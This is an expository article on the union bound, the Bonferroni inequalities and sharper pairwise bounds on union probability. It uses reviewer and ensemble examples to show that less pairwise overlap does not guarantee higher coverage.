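# Union-bound and Bonferroni inequalities, and what they show about diverse ensembles

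## What do the union bound and the Bonferroni lower bound say?

The union bound and the Bonferroni inequalities are results in elementary probability theory that limit the probability that at least one of several events happens, however the events depend on each other. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, states that this probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of the separate events. The Bonferroni lower bound starts from the same sum and subtracts, for each pair of events, the probability that both happen.

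These inequalities often come up in arguments about ensembles. An *ensemble* is a group of predictors, reviewers or safeguards (its *members*) whose outputs are combined. Many people hold that an ensemble does better when its members are *diverse*, which here means that their errors overlap little. The Bonferroni lower bound subtracts overlap, so it looks much like a proof of this claim, but how much it proves depends on details that are easy to miss. A small numerical example helps to show them.

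### Five reviewers

Suppose five people review the same documents, each document contains one fault, and each reviewer catches 10% of the faults. An *event* is something that either happens or does not happen on a given case. Here a case is one fault drawn at random, and the five events are "reviewer 1 catches it", "reviewer 2 catches it", and so on. A manager would care about the share of faults that at least one reviewer catches. This share is the team's *coverage*. An ensemble's coverage is the probability that at least one member is right.

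Coverage depends on more than each of the five reviewers' 10% catch rate. It is 10% if all five catch exactly the same faults, since four of them then add nothing, and 50% if no two ever catch the same fault. The difference comes from the *overlap* of two events, which is the probability that both happen. Every pair of reviewers overlaps by 10% in the first case and by 0% in the second.

Two events are *independent* when their overlap equals the product of their probabilities, which for these reviewers is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Knowing that reviewer 1 caught a fault then gives no information about whether reviewer 2 caught it. *Correlation* measures how far two events depart from independence. For two events with the same probability p, it is (overlap − p²)/(p(1 − p)), which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always happen together. If the two reviewers overlap by 5%, their correlation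 is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.44. Reviewer 2 then catches half of the faults that reviewer 1 catches, compared with a tenth if they were independent.

For more than two events, *pairwise independence* means that every two of them are independent. *Mutual independence* is stronger. It means that for any group of the events, the probability that all of them happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The standard example of the difference, due to Sergei Bernstein, uses two fair coins. Let the three events be "the first coin lands heads", "the second coin lands heads" and "exactly one coin lands heads". Each has probability 1/2 and each pair has overlap 1/4, so the events are pairwise independent. But all three can never happen at once, whereas mutual independence would give this probability 1/8. The probability that at least one happens is 3/4, since only two tails rule out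 all three, compared with 7/8 for three mutually independent events with the same probabilities. So the individual probabilities and pairwise overlaps do not always determine the coverage.

### The two proofs

Let X be the number of events that happen on a given case. In the example, X is the number of reviewers who catch the fault. Let S1 be the sum of the single-event probabilities, and let S2 be the sum, over all pairs of events, of the probability that both happen. Five reviewers make ten pairs, so S2 has ten terms in the example.

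The average of X over all cases is S1, since each event adds 1 to X exactly when it happens. The average of X(X − 1)/2 is S2, because if X reviewers catch a fault, there are X(X − 1)/2 pairs in which both reviewers caught it. The same reasoning works for triples and larger groups. *Bivariate Binomial Moments and Bonferroni-type Inequalities* (2015) traces the general identity to Emil Gumbel's work of 1936. The quantity 1{X ≥ 1} is 1 when at least one event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is the coverage.

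Both inequalities now come from comparing these quantities one case at a time.

| Reviewers who catch the fault (X) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1{X ≥ 1} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| X − X(X − 1)/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 |

The union bound is coverage ≤ S1. It holds because 1{X ≥ 1} ≤ X in every column, so the average of 1{X ≥ 1}, which is coverage, cannot exceed the average of X, which is S1.

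The lower bound follows from the inequality 1{X ≥ 1} ≥ X − X(X − 1)/2. When X is 0, both sides are 0. When X is 1 or more, the left side minus the right side is 1 − X + X(X − 1)/2, which factorises as (X − 1)(X − 2)/2. This is never negative, because X − 1 and X − 2 are consecutive whole numbers and so never have opposite signs. Averaging both sides of the inequality gives coverage ≥ S1 − S2.

Neither proof assumes either kind of independence, or anything else about how the events are related. The reviewers may have had the same teacher, copy from one another, or deliberately avoid one another's specialities. These relationships can change S2 and the coverage, but both bounds still hold, because the underlying comparison holds for each fault and therefore for any average over faults.

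The table also shows when each bound is inexact. The union bound overshoots whenever two or more reviewers catch the same fault, because it counts the fault once for each reviewer who catches it. It is exact when the events are disjoint, meaning that no two ever happen together, as *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) notes. The lower bound is still exact when two reviewers catch a fault, but it undershoots from three onward, and a fault that all five catch counts as −5 instead of 1. A few obvious faults that every reviewer catches can therefore make the lower bound much lower without reducing coverage.

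### The example, worked twice

In the first case, every pairwise overlap is 1%, as independence implies. Then S1 = 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 and S2 = 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so coverage lies between 0.40 and 0.50. If the reviewers are mutually independent, the chance that all five miss a fault is 0.9^5 ≈ 0.5905, so coverage is about 0.4095. If they are only pairwise independent, the two bounds still hold, but coverage may differ from 0.4095.

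Suppose that every overlap rises to 5%, a correlation of 0.44, while each reviewer's own probability stays at 10%. S1 is still 0.50, but S2 is now 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. The upper bound stays at 0.50 because it doesn't include the overlaps, while the lower bound, S1 − S2, falls to 0.

A lower bound of zero is useless here, since reviewer 1 alone catches 10%. The 5% overlaps could arise if 5% of the faults are so obvious that all five reviewers catch them, and each reviewer also catches a further 5% that nobody else does. Each then catches 10%, each pair overlaps by 5%, and coverage is 5% + 5 × 5% = 30%. Compared with the mutually independent team, coverage drops from about 41% to 30%, while the lower bound, which is only what S1 − S2 can guarantee, drops from 40% to zero. Other arrangements with the same overlaps give different coverage, and sharper formulas give a better lower bound from the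 same ten overlaps.

When the events are rare and not strongly correlated, the two bounds are nearly equal. If each reviewer independently catches only 0.1% of faults, S1 is 0.005 and S2 is 0.00001. Coverage then lies between 0.499% and 0.5%, so adding up the probabilities is accurate enough for most purposes. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* makes the same point for a much larger family of L events, each with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. When L is far smaller than 2ⁿ, the union bound's estimate of L/2ⁿ is asymptotically exact.

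### Inclusion–exclusion, and stopping early

The two bounds are the first two steps of an exact formula. Let S3 be the sum, over all triples of events, of the probability that all three happen, and define S4, S5 and so on in the same way. For n events, the *inclusion–exclusion* formula is

P(X ≥ 1) = S1 − S2 + S3 − S4 + … ± Sn,

with signs that alternate to the end. The idea is to correct a double count, then correct the correction, and so on. S1 counts a fault twice if two reviewers caught it, and S2 takes the surplus away. But S2 takes away too much when three caught it, so S3 puts some back.

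Adler, Karp and Ross (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*, give a short proof that again goes one case at a time. Write C(X, j) for the number of ways to choose j things out of X. If X is at least 1, expanding (1 − 1) to the power X gives

0 = 1 − X + C(X, 2) − C(X, 3) + …,

and rearranging gives X − C(X, 2) + C(X, 3) − … = 1. If X is 0, every term on the left is 0. Either way the alternating sum equals 1{X ≥ 1}. The average of C(X, j) is Sj, so averaging produces the formula.

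Cutting the inclusion-exclusion formula short gives the Bonferroni inequalities. The result is an upper bound after an odd number of terms and a lower bound after an even number. The union bound stops after one term and the Bonferroni lower bound after two. Adler and colleagues show that the size of the error after k terms is the average of C(X − 1, k), where X is the number of events that happen and the count is taken as 0 when X = 0. This average cannot be negative, so the truncated sum is too high by that amount when k is odd and too low when k is even.

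A numerical example in the same paper has six events with probabilities from 0.19 to 0.24, where the probability of every pair and every triple is the product of the separate probabilities. S1 is 1.29, which is useless as an upper bound because no probability exceeds 1. Subtracting S2, which is 0.6925, gives a lower bound of 0.5975. Adding S3, which is 0.1980, then gives an upper bound of 0.7955. If the events were mutually independent, the true value would be about 0.766, which lies between these two bounds.

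Adding a term does not always tighten the bound. It does for the mutually independent reviewers, whose successive sums are 0.50, 0.40, 0.41, 0.4095 and 0.40951, the last of which is the exact value. For the team with the obvious faults, the sums are 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.30, so the third term returns the upper bound to 0.50. High overlap makes the early terms large, so the sum fluctuates widely before it settles.

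Stopping at pairs also has a practical advantage, because it leaves far fewer terms to obtain. Twenty members have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and more than a million combinations in all. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Bonferroni inequalities* warns that when the terms are known only approximately, the errors in so many terms can add up and make the bounds meaningless.

### What the single probabilities settle by themselves

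Suppose nobody has measured any overlaps. The limits are then

largest single probability ≤ P(X ≥ 1) ≤ S1, or 1 if S1 is more than 1.

For the five reviewers, the limits are 10% and 50%. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, credit George Boole with the limits and Maurice Fréchet with the proof that they are the best possible. A bound is *sharp* if some set of events consistent with the given information attains it, so nobody can improve it without more information.

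Both limits are sharp. To see this, we can represent the cases as points on a line of length 1, and each event as a stretch of the line as long as its probability. If all the stretches start at the left end, they cover only as much as the longest one. If they are laid end to end, they cover the sum of their lengths, or the whole line if the sum is more than 1 (a stretch that runs off the right end can continue from the left). Kaski and colleagues point out that the Bonferroni inequalities, which use overlaps, are not best possible, and the zero floor above is an example.

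### From being right to being wrong

So far the events have been successes, but arguments about diversity are usually about errors. Converting from one to the other is simple, but it requires a condition that people tend to leave out.

Coverage is the probability that at least one member is right on a case, so it equals one minus the *all-wrong rate*, the probability that every member is wrong on the same case. The mutually independent reviewers have coverage of 41%, so their all-wrong rate is 59%.

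For two members, the probability that both are wrong is their *double fault*. Let the members' accuracies be a and b, let r be the probability that both are right and let w be their double fault. Exactly one of them is right with the remaining probability, 1 − r − w. Adding the two accuracies counts the cases where both are right twice and the cases where one is right once, so a + b = 2r + (1 − r − w), which simplifies to

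r = a + b − 1 + w.

When two members' accuracies are fixed, the overlap of their successes and the overlap of their errors rise and fall by the same amount. Two reviewers who each catch 10% and overlap by 1% have a double fault of 81%. If the overlap of their catches rises to 5%, the double fault rises to 85%. The correlation between the members is also the same whether it is calculated from their successes or their errors.

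Less overlap between right answers guarantees fewer shared errors only if the members' accuracies are held fixed. Suppose two independent members are each right 90% of the time, and both improve to 95%. The probability that both are right rises from 81% to about 90%, while the probability that both are wrong (their double fault) falls from 1% to 0.25%. Here the overlap rises because the members have improved. When ensembles differ in their members' accuracies, the overlap alone cannot show how much of the difference between them comes from accuracy and how much from diversity.

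The inequalities also apply to errors. If five members are each wrong on 1% of cases, the union bound implies that at least one is wrong on at most 5% of cases, so all five are right on at least 95%. Statisticians use the same step in the Bonferroni correction when they run many tests at once. Coverage, however, depends on how often every member is wrong, not on how often at least one is.

### Where the inequalities came from

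In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), Boole stated the limits that follow from single probabilities. The probability of a double fault cannot be negative, so the formula above implies a related limit, that two members are both right with probability at least a + b − 1. Augustus De Morgan had reasoned this way slightly earlier, arguing that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, then some have both.

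The longer alternating inequalities go back to the eighteenth century for discrete probability spaces, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, and Károly Jordan published them for general probability spaces in 1927. They are named after Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, an Italian professor of financial mathematics, because he used them extensively.

MacTutor's *Carlo Emilio Bonferroni*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive, describes two papers. The first, from 1935, was about life assurance for groups of people, and did not make the usual assumption that the assured lives are independent. Married couples' lives, for example, may not be independent because they share a house and a car. The second, from 1936, gave the general inequalities, which bound the probability that none of the events happens. This probability is at least 1 − S1, at most 1 − S1 +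 S2, and so on. If the events are members' successes, it is the all-wrong rate. The lower bound 1 − S1 was already Boole's, and MacTutor suggests that Bonferroni may have taken up the subject after hearing Francesco Paolo Cantelli lecture on Boole's inequality at a congress in Bologna in 1928.

Fréchet was working on the same questions in those years, beginning with *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). In *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités* (1940), he described the many recent efforts to drop the assumption of independence, "si commode mais si étroite" (so convenient but so narrow). A book he published that year and William Feller's 1950 textbook made Bonferroni's inequalities widely known.

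## What are the tightest bounds that pairwise overlaps allow?

For the five reviewers with 5% overlaps, the Bonferroni lower bound and the union bound only limit coverage to between 0 and 50%. Slightly more complicated inequalities narrow this to between 16.7% and 30% using the same overlaps. The team with the obvious faults reaches 30%.

### A better lower bound from the same two sums

The Bonferroni lower bound does badly here because X − X(X − 1)/2 drops to −5 for a fault that all five reviewers catch. (X is still the number of events that happen on a given case.) A different mixture of X and X(X − 1)/2 avoids the drop. Choose any whole number k from 1 upward. Then

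(X − k)(X − k − 1) ≥ 0,

because X is a whole number too, and so cannot lie strictly between k and k + 1. Multiplying out, dividing by k(k + 1) and rearranging gives

1 ≥ 2X/(k + 1) − [2/(k(k + 1))] × X(X − 1)/2.

When X is 0 the right side is 0, so the right side never exceeds 1{X ≥ 1}. Averaging over all cases, as in the proof of the Bonferroni lower bound, then gives

coverage ≥ 2·S1/(k + 1) − 2·S2/(k(k + 1)).

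When k = 1, this is the Bonferroni lower bound, S1 − S2. Larger values of k undercount faults that only one reviewer catches, but they undercount faults that many reviewers catch by much less than k = 1 does.

| Reviewers who catch the fault (X) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution to coverage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1 (Bonferroni) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
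| k = 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Going from k − 1 to k raises the bound as long as k − 1 is less than 2·S2/S1, so the best k is 2·S2/S1 rounded down, plus 1. If we pick one of the reviewers' catches at random, this ratio is the average number of other reviewers who caught the same fault. For the reviewers with 5% overlaps, the ratio is 2 × 0.5/0.5 = 2, so the best k is 3 and the bound is 0.25 − 0.083, or 16.7%.

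Dawson and Sankoff published this bound in 1967, and Galambos (1977) simplified the proof that no better bound is possible from S1 and S2 alone. The Bonferroni lower bound is therefore the best possible from these two sums only when 2·S2 ≤ S1, that is, when reviewers share each catch with at most one colleague on average. The reviewers with 1% overlaps meet this condition, since their ratio is 0.4.

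Ensembles of accurate members do not come close to meeting it. Suppose five members are each right 90% of the time and every pair is right together 82% of the time. S1 is 4.5 and S2 is 8.2, so the Bonferroni lower bound is −3.7. The Dawson–Sankoff bound, with k = 4, is much better at 0.98, but any two of these members achieve that without the other three, since 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.98. Whenever the best k is one less than the number of members, the bound equals the average coverage of a pair.

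### The two extreme teams

*A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) proves that the Dawson–Sankoff bound is sharp by constructing events that attain it. For S1 = S2 = 0.5, the construction has three reviewers who all catch the same 16.7% of the faults and two who catch none. These reviewers have the same S1 and S2 as our five, but each of ours catches 10%. Knowing each reviewer's rate and each pairwise overlap could raise the lower bound.

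Five reviewers can form ten different trios. Suppose each trio has a separate 1.67% of the faults, which all three of its members catch and the other two reviewers miss. Each reviewer belongs to six trios and so catches 10% of the faults. Each pair belongs to three trios, so both of its members catch the same 5%. Together, the five reviewers catch 16.7%.

The upper limit has an equally short proof. Let n be the number of events. If X is between 1 and n, then (X − 1)(n − X) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

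1 ≤ X − (2/n) × X(X − 1)/2.

When X is 0, the right side is 0. Averaging therefore gives coverage ≤ S1 − 2·S2/n. In *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, Boros traces this bound to Kwerel's 1975 work and two later papers. For the five reviewers, it is 0.5 − 0.2, or 30%. The bound is exact if every fault has zero, one or n catchers, as is true for the team with the obvious faults.

Both teams match every individual probability and every overlap, so even a manager with the complete table of ten overlaps can't narrow the interval further than 16.7% to 30%. With only the individual probabilities, the interval was 10% to 50%. For the reviewers with 1% overlaps, the same two formulas give 40% to 46%.

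The team with faults that everyone catches has the higher coverage because the overlaps are fixed. A fault that all five members catch counts toward ten overlaps, so 5% of the faults are enough to produce all of the overlap, and half of the team's catches remain for faults that only one member finds. In the team of trios, each shared fault counts toward only three overlaps, so producing the same total uses every catch.

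### Sharing out the credit for each fault

Several other lower bounds use each member's own figures instead of sums over the team. The easiest way to see how they work is to share out credit. If X reviewers catch a fault, each gets 1/X of the credit for it. The credit for each caught fault adds up to 1, so the reviewers' total credit equals the coverage.

A reviewer's credit is the reviewer's catch rate multiplied by the average of 1/X over the faults that he or she catches. The overlaps do not determine that average. They do determine the average of X over the same faults, which is

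m = 1 + (sum of the reviewer's overlaps)/(the reviewer's catch rate).

For each of the five reviewers, m = 1 + 0.20/0.10 = 3. Because the curve 1/x bends upward, the average of 1/X is at least 1/m. A reviewer with catch rate p therefore has credit of at least p/m, which equals p²/(p + the sum of the reviewer's overlaps). Adding these minimum credits over all reviewers gives de Caen's bound, which appeared in *A lower bound on the probability of a union* (1997).

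An older bound uses one average for the whole team. The average of X over all catches is 1 + 2·S2/S1, and dividing S1 by it gives

coverage ≥ S1²/(S1 + 2·S2).

This inequality comes from Chung and Erdős's *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma* (1952), a paper about when infinitely many events in a sequence happen. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to X and 1{X ≥ 1} also proves it. The bound is exact when every caught fault is caught by the same number of reviewers, so it also gives 16.7% for the five reviewers with 5% overlaps. With 1% overlaps it gives 35.7%, which is weaker than Bonferroni's 40%.

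Neither argument uses the fact that X is a whole number. Suppose the average of X over a reviewer's catches is 1.5. No fault has one and a half catchers, so this reviewer must have a mixture of faults caught alone and faults caught with others. The average of 1/X is lowest if half the faults have one catcher and half have two, and then it is 0.75, compared with 1/1.5 = 0.667 from the curve. In general, if m lies between the whole numbers k and k + 1, the average of 1/X is at least

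(2k + 1 − m)/(k(k + 1)),

which is the height at m of the straight line that joins the curve's points at k and k + 1. Using this line for the whole team gives the Dawson–Sankoff bound again. Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara (2000), in *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events*, used it for each member separately. The four bounds fit into a small table.

| | One average for the whole team | A separate average for each member |
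|---|---|---|
| Average of 1/X is at least 1/m | Chung–Erdős | de Caen |
| The same, using that X is whole | Dawson–Sankoff | Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara |

The straight line exceeds the curve by the largest factor at m = 1.5, where 0.75/0.667 = 9/8. The Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara bound is therefore at most 9/8 times de Caen's, and Yang and colleagues give a short proof of this. Kuai and colleagues give an example that attains this factor. In its simplest form, two events each have probability 2/3 and overlap with probability 1/3, so their true coverage is 1. De Caen's bound gives 8/9 and the Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara bound gives 1.

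The Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara bound is never worse than de Caen's or Dawson and Sankoff's, but neither of those two is always better than the other. Kuai and colleagues computed all three bounds for four small systems of six or seven events. De Caen's bound was higher than Dawson and Sankoff's in three systems and lower in the fourth, at 0.876 against 0.888. The Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara bound was the highest in all four, but was still between 5 and 8 percentage points below the true coverage.

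The Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara bound also isn't sharp. *Lower Bounds on the Probability of a Finite Union of Events* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2014) gives a counterexample with three events of probability 10%, 20% and 20%. The first event's overlaps with the other two add up to 11%, and the overlaps of each of the other events add up to 6.5%. The bound on the probability of the union is 38.3%. But the first event's overlaps exceed its own probability by 1 percentage point, so all three events must happen together at least 1% of the time. By inclusion–exclusion, the union then has a probability of at least 39%. The bound is too low because it uses the worst case for each event separately, and these worst cases can contradict each other.

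### Leaving members out

Another way to improve on Bonferroni is to ignore some of the members. A whole team covers at least as much as any part of it, so S1 − S2 computed for some of the members is a valid lower bound for all of them. In 1968, Kounias proposed using the subset that gives the highest value. For the reviewers with 5% overlaps, two reviewers give 0.20 − 0.05 = 15%, three give 0.30 − 0.15 = 15%, and four or five give lower values. The best subset's bound is therefore slightly below the sharp bound of 16.7%.

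In less symmetrical cases, this simple idea can give a tighter bound than all four of those above. One system that Kuai and colleagues tested has six events and a true coverage of 0.674. *Graph-based upper bounds for the probability of the union of events* (Veneziani, 2008) lists all of its single probabilities and overlaps. Events 1, 2 and 4 have probabilities 0.268, 0.312 and 0.172. Events 1 and 2 never happen together, and event 4 overlaps with them by 0.033 and 0.045. Kounias's bound for these three events is 0.752 − 0.078 = 0.674, which is the true coverage of all six. Bonferroni's lower bound for the six events is 0.129, and the Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara bound is 0.623. The formulas based on averages do worse because they add up each event's overlaps, which hides the fact that events 1 and 2 never happen together.

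The drawback is that n members have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Yang and colleagues describe a stepwise search that looks for a good subset without trying them all. The search can miss the best subset, but any subset it finds still gives a valid bound.

Gallot and Kounias gave each member an adjustable weight, instead of only including or excluding it as Kounias's subsets do. If member i has weight cᵢ, the bound is the square of the weighted sum of the single probabilities, divided by the sum of cᵢcⱼ × P(i and j both happen) over all i and j, including i = j. Equal weights give the Chung–Erdős bound, so the best weights give a bound at least as high. This method uses every overlap separately, but Yang and colleagues found cases in which the Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara bound, which needs only the total of each member's overlaps, is higher.

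### An upper bound from a tree

For the upper limit, the most useful bound subtracts some of the overlaps from S1 and leaves the others alone. Draw the n events as points and connect them with n − 1 lines that form a *tree*, which means that the lines link all the points and contain no closed loop. Then

coverage ≤ S1 − (sum of the overlaps along the lines of the tree).

To prove this, we look at a single case in which X events happen and keep only the lines that join two of those events. These lines still contain no loop, so if X is at least 1, there are at most X − 1 of them. X minus the number of remaining lines is therefore at least 1 if any event happens and 0 if none does. Averaging over all cases turns X into S1 and each line into the overlap of its two events.

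Any tree gives a valid bound, and the best tree is the one with the largest total overlap. Hunter (1976), in *An upper bound for the probability of a union*, pointed out that Kruskal's algorithm finds this tree easily. It goes through the pairs from largest overlap to smallest and joins each pair with a line unless that would close a loop. Worsley rediscovered the bound in 1982, which is why many authors call it the Hunter–Worsley bound.

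For the five reviewers, every tree has four lines and gives the sharp value, 0.50 − 4 × 0.05 = 30%. The best tree's bound is never worse than S1 − 2·S2/n. A star is a tree that joins one event to all the others. Averaged over the n possible centres, a star subtracts exactly 2·S2/n, so the best star subtracts at least that much. Kounias had published the best-star upper bound in 1968.

In the system of six events, the best tree gives an upper bound of 0.891, while S1 − 2·S2/n is above 1 and so useless. Veneziani obtains 0.813 and states that this is the best possible value for these overlaps. The improvement again comes from events 1 and 2, which never happen together. A tree on six events has only five lines, but Veneziani's bound in effect subtracts seven overlaps, those of events 1 and 2 with each of events 3, 5 and 6, and that of event 4 with event 6. Seven lines on six points must contain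 loops, but here every loop passes through both event 1 and event 2. At least one of these two events is absent in any given case, so the lines between the events that do occur contain no loop and the proof still works.

| Bound on coverage | Five reviewers, 5% overlaps | Six-event system (true value 0.674) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni lower bound | 0 | 0.129 |
| Chung–Erdős | 0.167 | 0.602 |
| Dawson–Sankoff | 0.167 | 0.615 |
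| de Caen | 0.167 | 0.615 |
| Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara | 0.167 | 0.623 |
| Kounias's best subset | 0.150 | 0.674 |
| **Sharp interval** | **0.167 to 0.300** | **0.674 to 0.813** |
| Hunter–Worsley | 0.300 | 0.891 |
| S1 − 2·S2/n, or 1 if smaller | 0.300 | 1 |
| Union bound, or 1 if smaller | 0.500 | 1 |

Pairwise overlaps sometimes cannot improve on the union bound. *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem* (Fried and Yaron, 2026) studies a randomised method for deciding whether certain logical formulas are true. The method repeats each step until a union bound over many possible failures is small enough, and the repetitions make it very slow. For one natural family of formulas, Fried and Yaron prove that the union bound is essentially exact and that no bound based on pairwise correlations would save a single repetition.

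### Finding the best interval for any table of overlaps

Hailperin showed in 1965 how to find the sharp interval for any table of single probabilities and overlaps. For n members there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of right and wrong answers: nobody is right, only member 1 is right, and so on. Give each combination an unknown probability. These unknowns have to meet the following conditions:

- None is negative, and they all add up to 1.
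- For each member, the combinations in which that member is right add up to the member's known probability.
- For each pair, the combinations in which both are right add up to the pair's known overlap.

Coverage is 1 minus the probability of the combination in which nobody is right. Finding its lowest and highest possible values is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the conditions are linear. The resulting bounds are sharp because any probabilities that meet the conditions describe a possible set of events. Boros notes that the same program, with a different objective, bounds the probability that at least r of the n events happen.

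Veneziani writes out the program for three events that each have probability 1/2 and overlap by 1/4 in every pair. It has eight unknowns, and the highest possible coverage is 1. Two fair coins give this coverage if the events are "the first coin lands heads", "the second coin lands heads" and "the coins land alike", because at least one of these always happens. If the third event is instead "exactly one coin lands heads", as in Bernstein's example, the probabilities and overlaps are the same but coverage is 3/4, the lowest value the Dawson–Sankoff bound allows.

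Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and here the dual explains why so many of the proofs look alike. Suppose each member and each pair has a weight, and the weights of the members and pairs in any non-empty group add up to at most 1. Then the weighted sum of the known probabilities is a lower bound on coverage. If the weights in every group add up to at least 1, the sum is an upper bound. Bonferroni's bound gives each member a weight of 1 and each pair a weight of −1, and the tree bound differs only in giving pairs off the tree a weight of 0. The best weights give the sharp bound, but the condition has to be checked for all 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Boros and three co-authors therefore looked for restricted kinds of weights that a computer can check quickly. They proved that if no pair may have a positive weight, the best upper bound always comes from a tree.

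Hailperin's program has 32 unknowns for five members, about a million for 20, and more than a quadrillion for 50. This growth alone does not prove that the problem is hard, but Kaski and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding the lowest possible coverage is *NP-hard*, and so is finding the highest. A general method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the input could therefore also be used to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

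The proof for the lowest coverage starts from a graph, which is a set of n points with lines between some of them. Each point becomes an event with probability 1/n, and two events have zero overlap if a line joins their points. Keeping coverage low means packing the events into as few cases as possible, but events joined by a line can't share a case. This is like fitting exams into as few time slots as possible when some pairs of exams have students in common. The lowest coverage is 1/n times the graph's *fractional chromatic number*, which is the smallest number of slots needed if an exam may be split between slots. Computing that number was already known to be NP-hard.

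For instance, suppose five events with probability 20% each are arranged in a ring, and neighbours never happen together. At most two events can then share a case, so coverage is at least half of S1, or 50%. Coverage is exactly 50% if each of the five non-neighbouring pairs happens together in its own 10% of cases. The tightest bound is easy to find for a ring, but not for large irregular graphs.

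This construction specifies the overlaps of only the joined pairs. The proof for the highest coverage, which uses the problem of finding a large group of mutually connected points in a graph, specifies the overlaps of all pairs. So the highest coverage can still be hard to find even when every pairwise overlap is known.

Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether an arbitrary table of probabilities and overlaps is consistent, meaning that some set of events fits it. This left open whether the tightest bounds are easier to find for tables measured on one set of cases, which are always consistent. Kaski and colleagues' result applies to consistent tables too.

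For an ensemble of up to about 20 members, the practical consequences are small, because a computer can solve Hailperin's program directly. Size also doesn't matter if all members have the same accuracy and all pairs the same overlap, because the Dawson–Sankoff lower bound and the upper bound S1 − 2·S2/n (or 1, if that is smaller) are then sharp. For a large ensemble with an irregular table, one can compute several of the quick bounds and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The resulting interval is correct, but there may be no way to tell how much wider it is than necessary. A compromise is to use only each member's probability and the sum of that member's overlaps. Yang and colleagues give a linear program that finds the sharp lower bound from this information, with only n² − n + 1 unknowns, or 2,451 for 50 members.

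These bounds are often unnecessary, because anyone who has run every member on the same cases can count the cases on which at least one member was right. They are useful when only the pairwise figures are available, for example because different people tested different pairs.

### Adding the triple overlaps

The two extreme teams of reviewers have the same pairwise overlaps, so they must differ in the overlaps among three or more reviewers. The sum of the triple overlaps, S3, is 0.167 for the team of trios and 0.5 for the team with the obvious faults.

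Adding S3 in full to S1 − S2 gives the next Bonferroni upper bound. Adler and colleagues show that adding only a fraction of it gives a lower bound:

coverage ≥ S1 − S2 + (3/n)·S3.

When X events happen, S1 − S2 is too low by (X − 1)(X − 2)/2. The X events contain X(X − 1)(X − 2)/6 trios, so the shortfall is 3/X times the number of trios. Since X is at most n, the shortfall is at least 3/n times the number of trios, and averaging gives the result. Adler and colleagues point out that the bound is equivalent to an older one by Margaritescu, and they found a much simpler proof of it.

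In their example with six events, where S1 − S2 is 0.5975, the extra term raises the lower bound to 0.6965. The Dawson–Sankoff bound, which doesn't use S3, is 0.629. If the individual triple overlaps are known, the bound can be improved further by numbering the events and adding, for each pair, the largest triple overlap that the pair has with any later event. This gives 0.7032, compared with a true value of about 0.766 if the events are mutually independent.

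For the team with the obvious faults, the bound is 0 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, which equals its coverage. For the team of trios it is only 10%, which is weaker than the 16.7% that Dawson and Sankoff's formula gives without using triples. The sharp lower bound from S1, S2 and S3, which Boros lists, has several cases, as the Dawson–Sankoff bound does, and S1 − S2 + (3/n)·S3 is the first. The case that applies to the team of trios gives 16.7%. The matching sharp upper bounds are also 16.7% for the team of trios and 30% for the team with the obvious faults, so the three sums determine each team's coverage.

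## Does less overlap make it likelier that at least one member is right?

The team of trios and the team with the obvious faults have identical pairwise overlaps, yet one covers nearly twice as much as the other. This is awkward for a common argument that diversity raises coverage. The argument has four steps:

1. For each member, "this member is right" is an event, and coverage is the probability that at least one of these events happens.
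2. By the Bonferroni lower bound, coverage is at least S1 − S2.
3. If the members' accuracies stay the same and their overlaps fall, S1 stays the same and S2 falls, so S1 − S2 rises.
4. Therefore the ensemble with less overlap has higher coverage.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct. Step 4 is also correct for two members, because there is only one pair and no triple, so coverage equals S1 − S2 exactly. If two members are each right 70% of the time and both right 49% of the time, coverage is 91%. If the overlap falls to 45%, coverage rises to 95%.

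With three members, coverage is S1 − S2 + S3, and a change that lowers S2 may lower S3 by even more. If S1 stays the same, coverage then falls even though its lower bound, S1 − S2, rises. Step 4 is wrong because it treats this lower bound as if it were coverage.

### Two groups that the bound puts in the wrong order

Here are two groups of three members. Every member of either group is right 40% of the time.

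| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of each pair | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Probability that all three are right | 0 | 0.20 |
| Probability that exactly two are right | 0.45 | 0 |
| Probability that exactly one is right | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| S1 − S2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **Coverage** | **0.75** | **0.80** |

Group A has less overlap and a much higher Bonferroni bound, but Group B has higher coverage. Group B resembles the team with the obvious faults because its members duplicate each other only on the 20% of cases where all three are right. Group A's members duplicate each other on 45% of cases, with exactly two members right each time.

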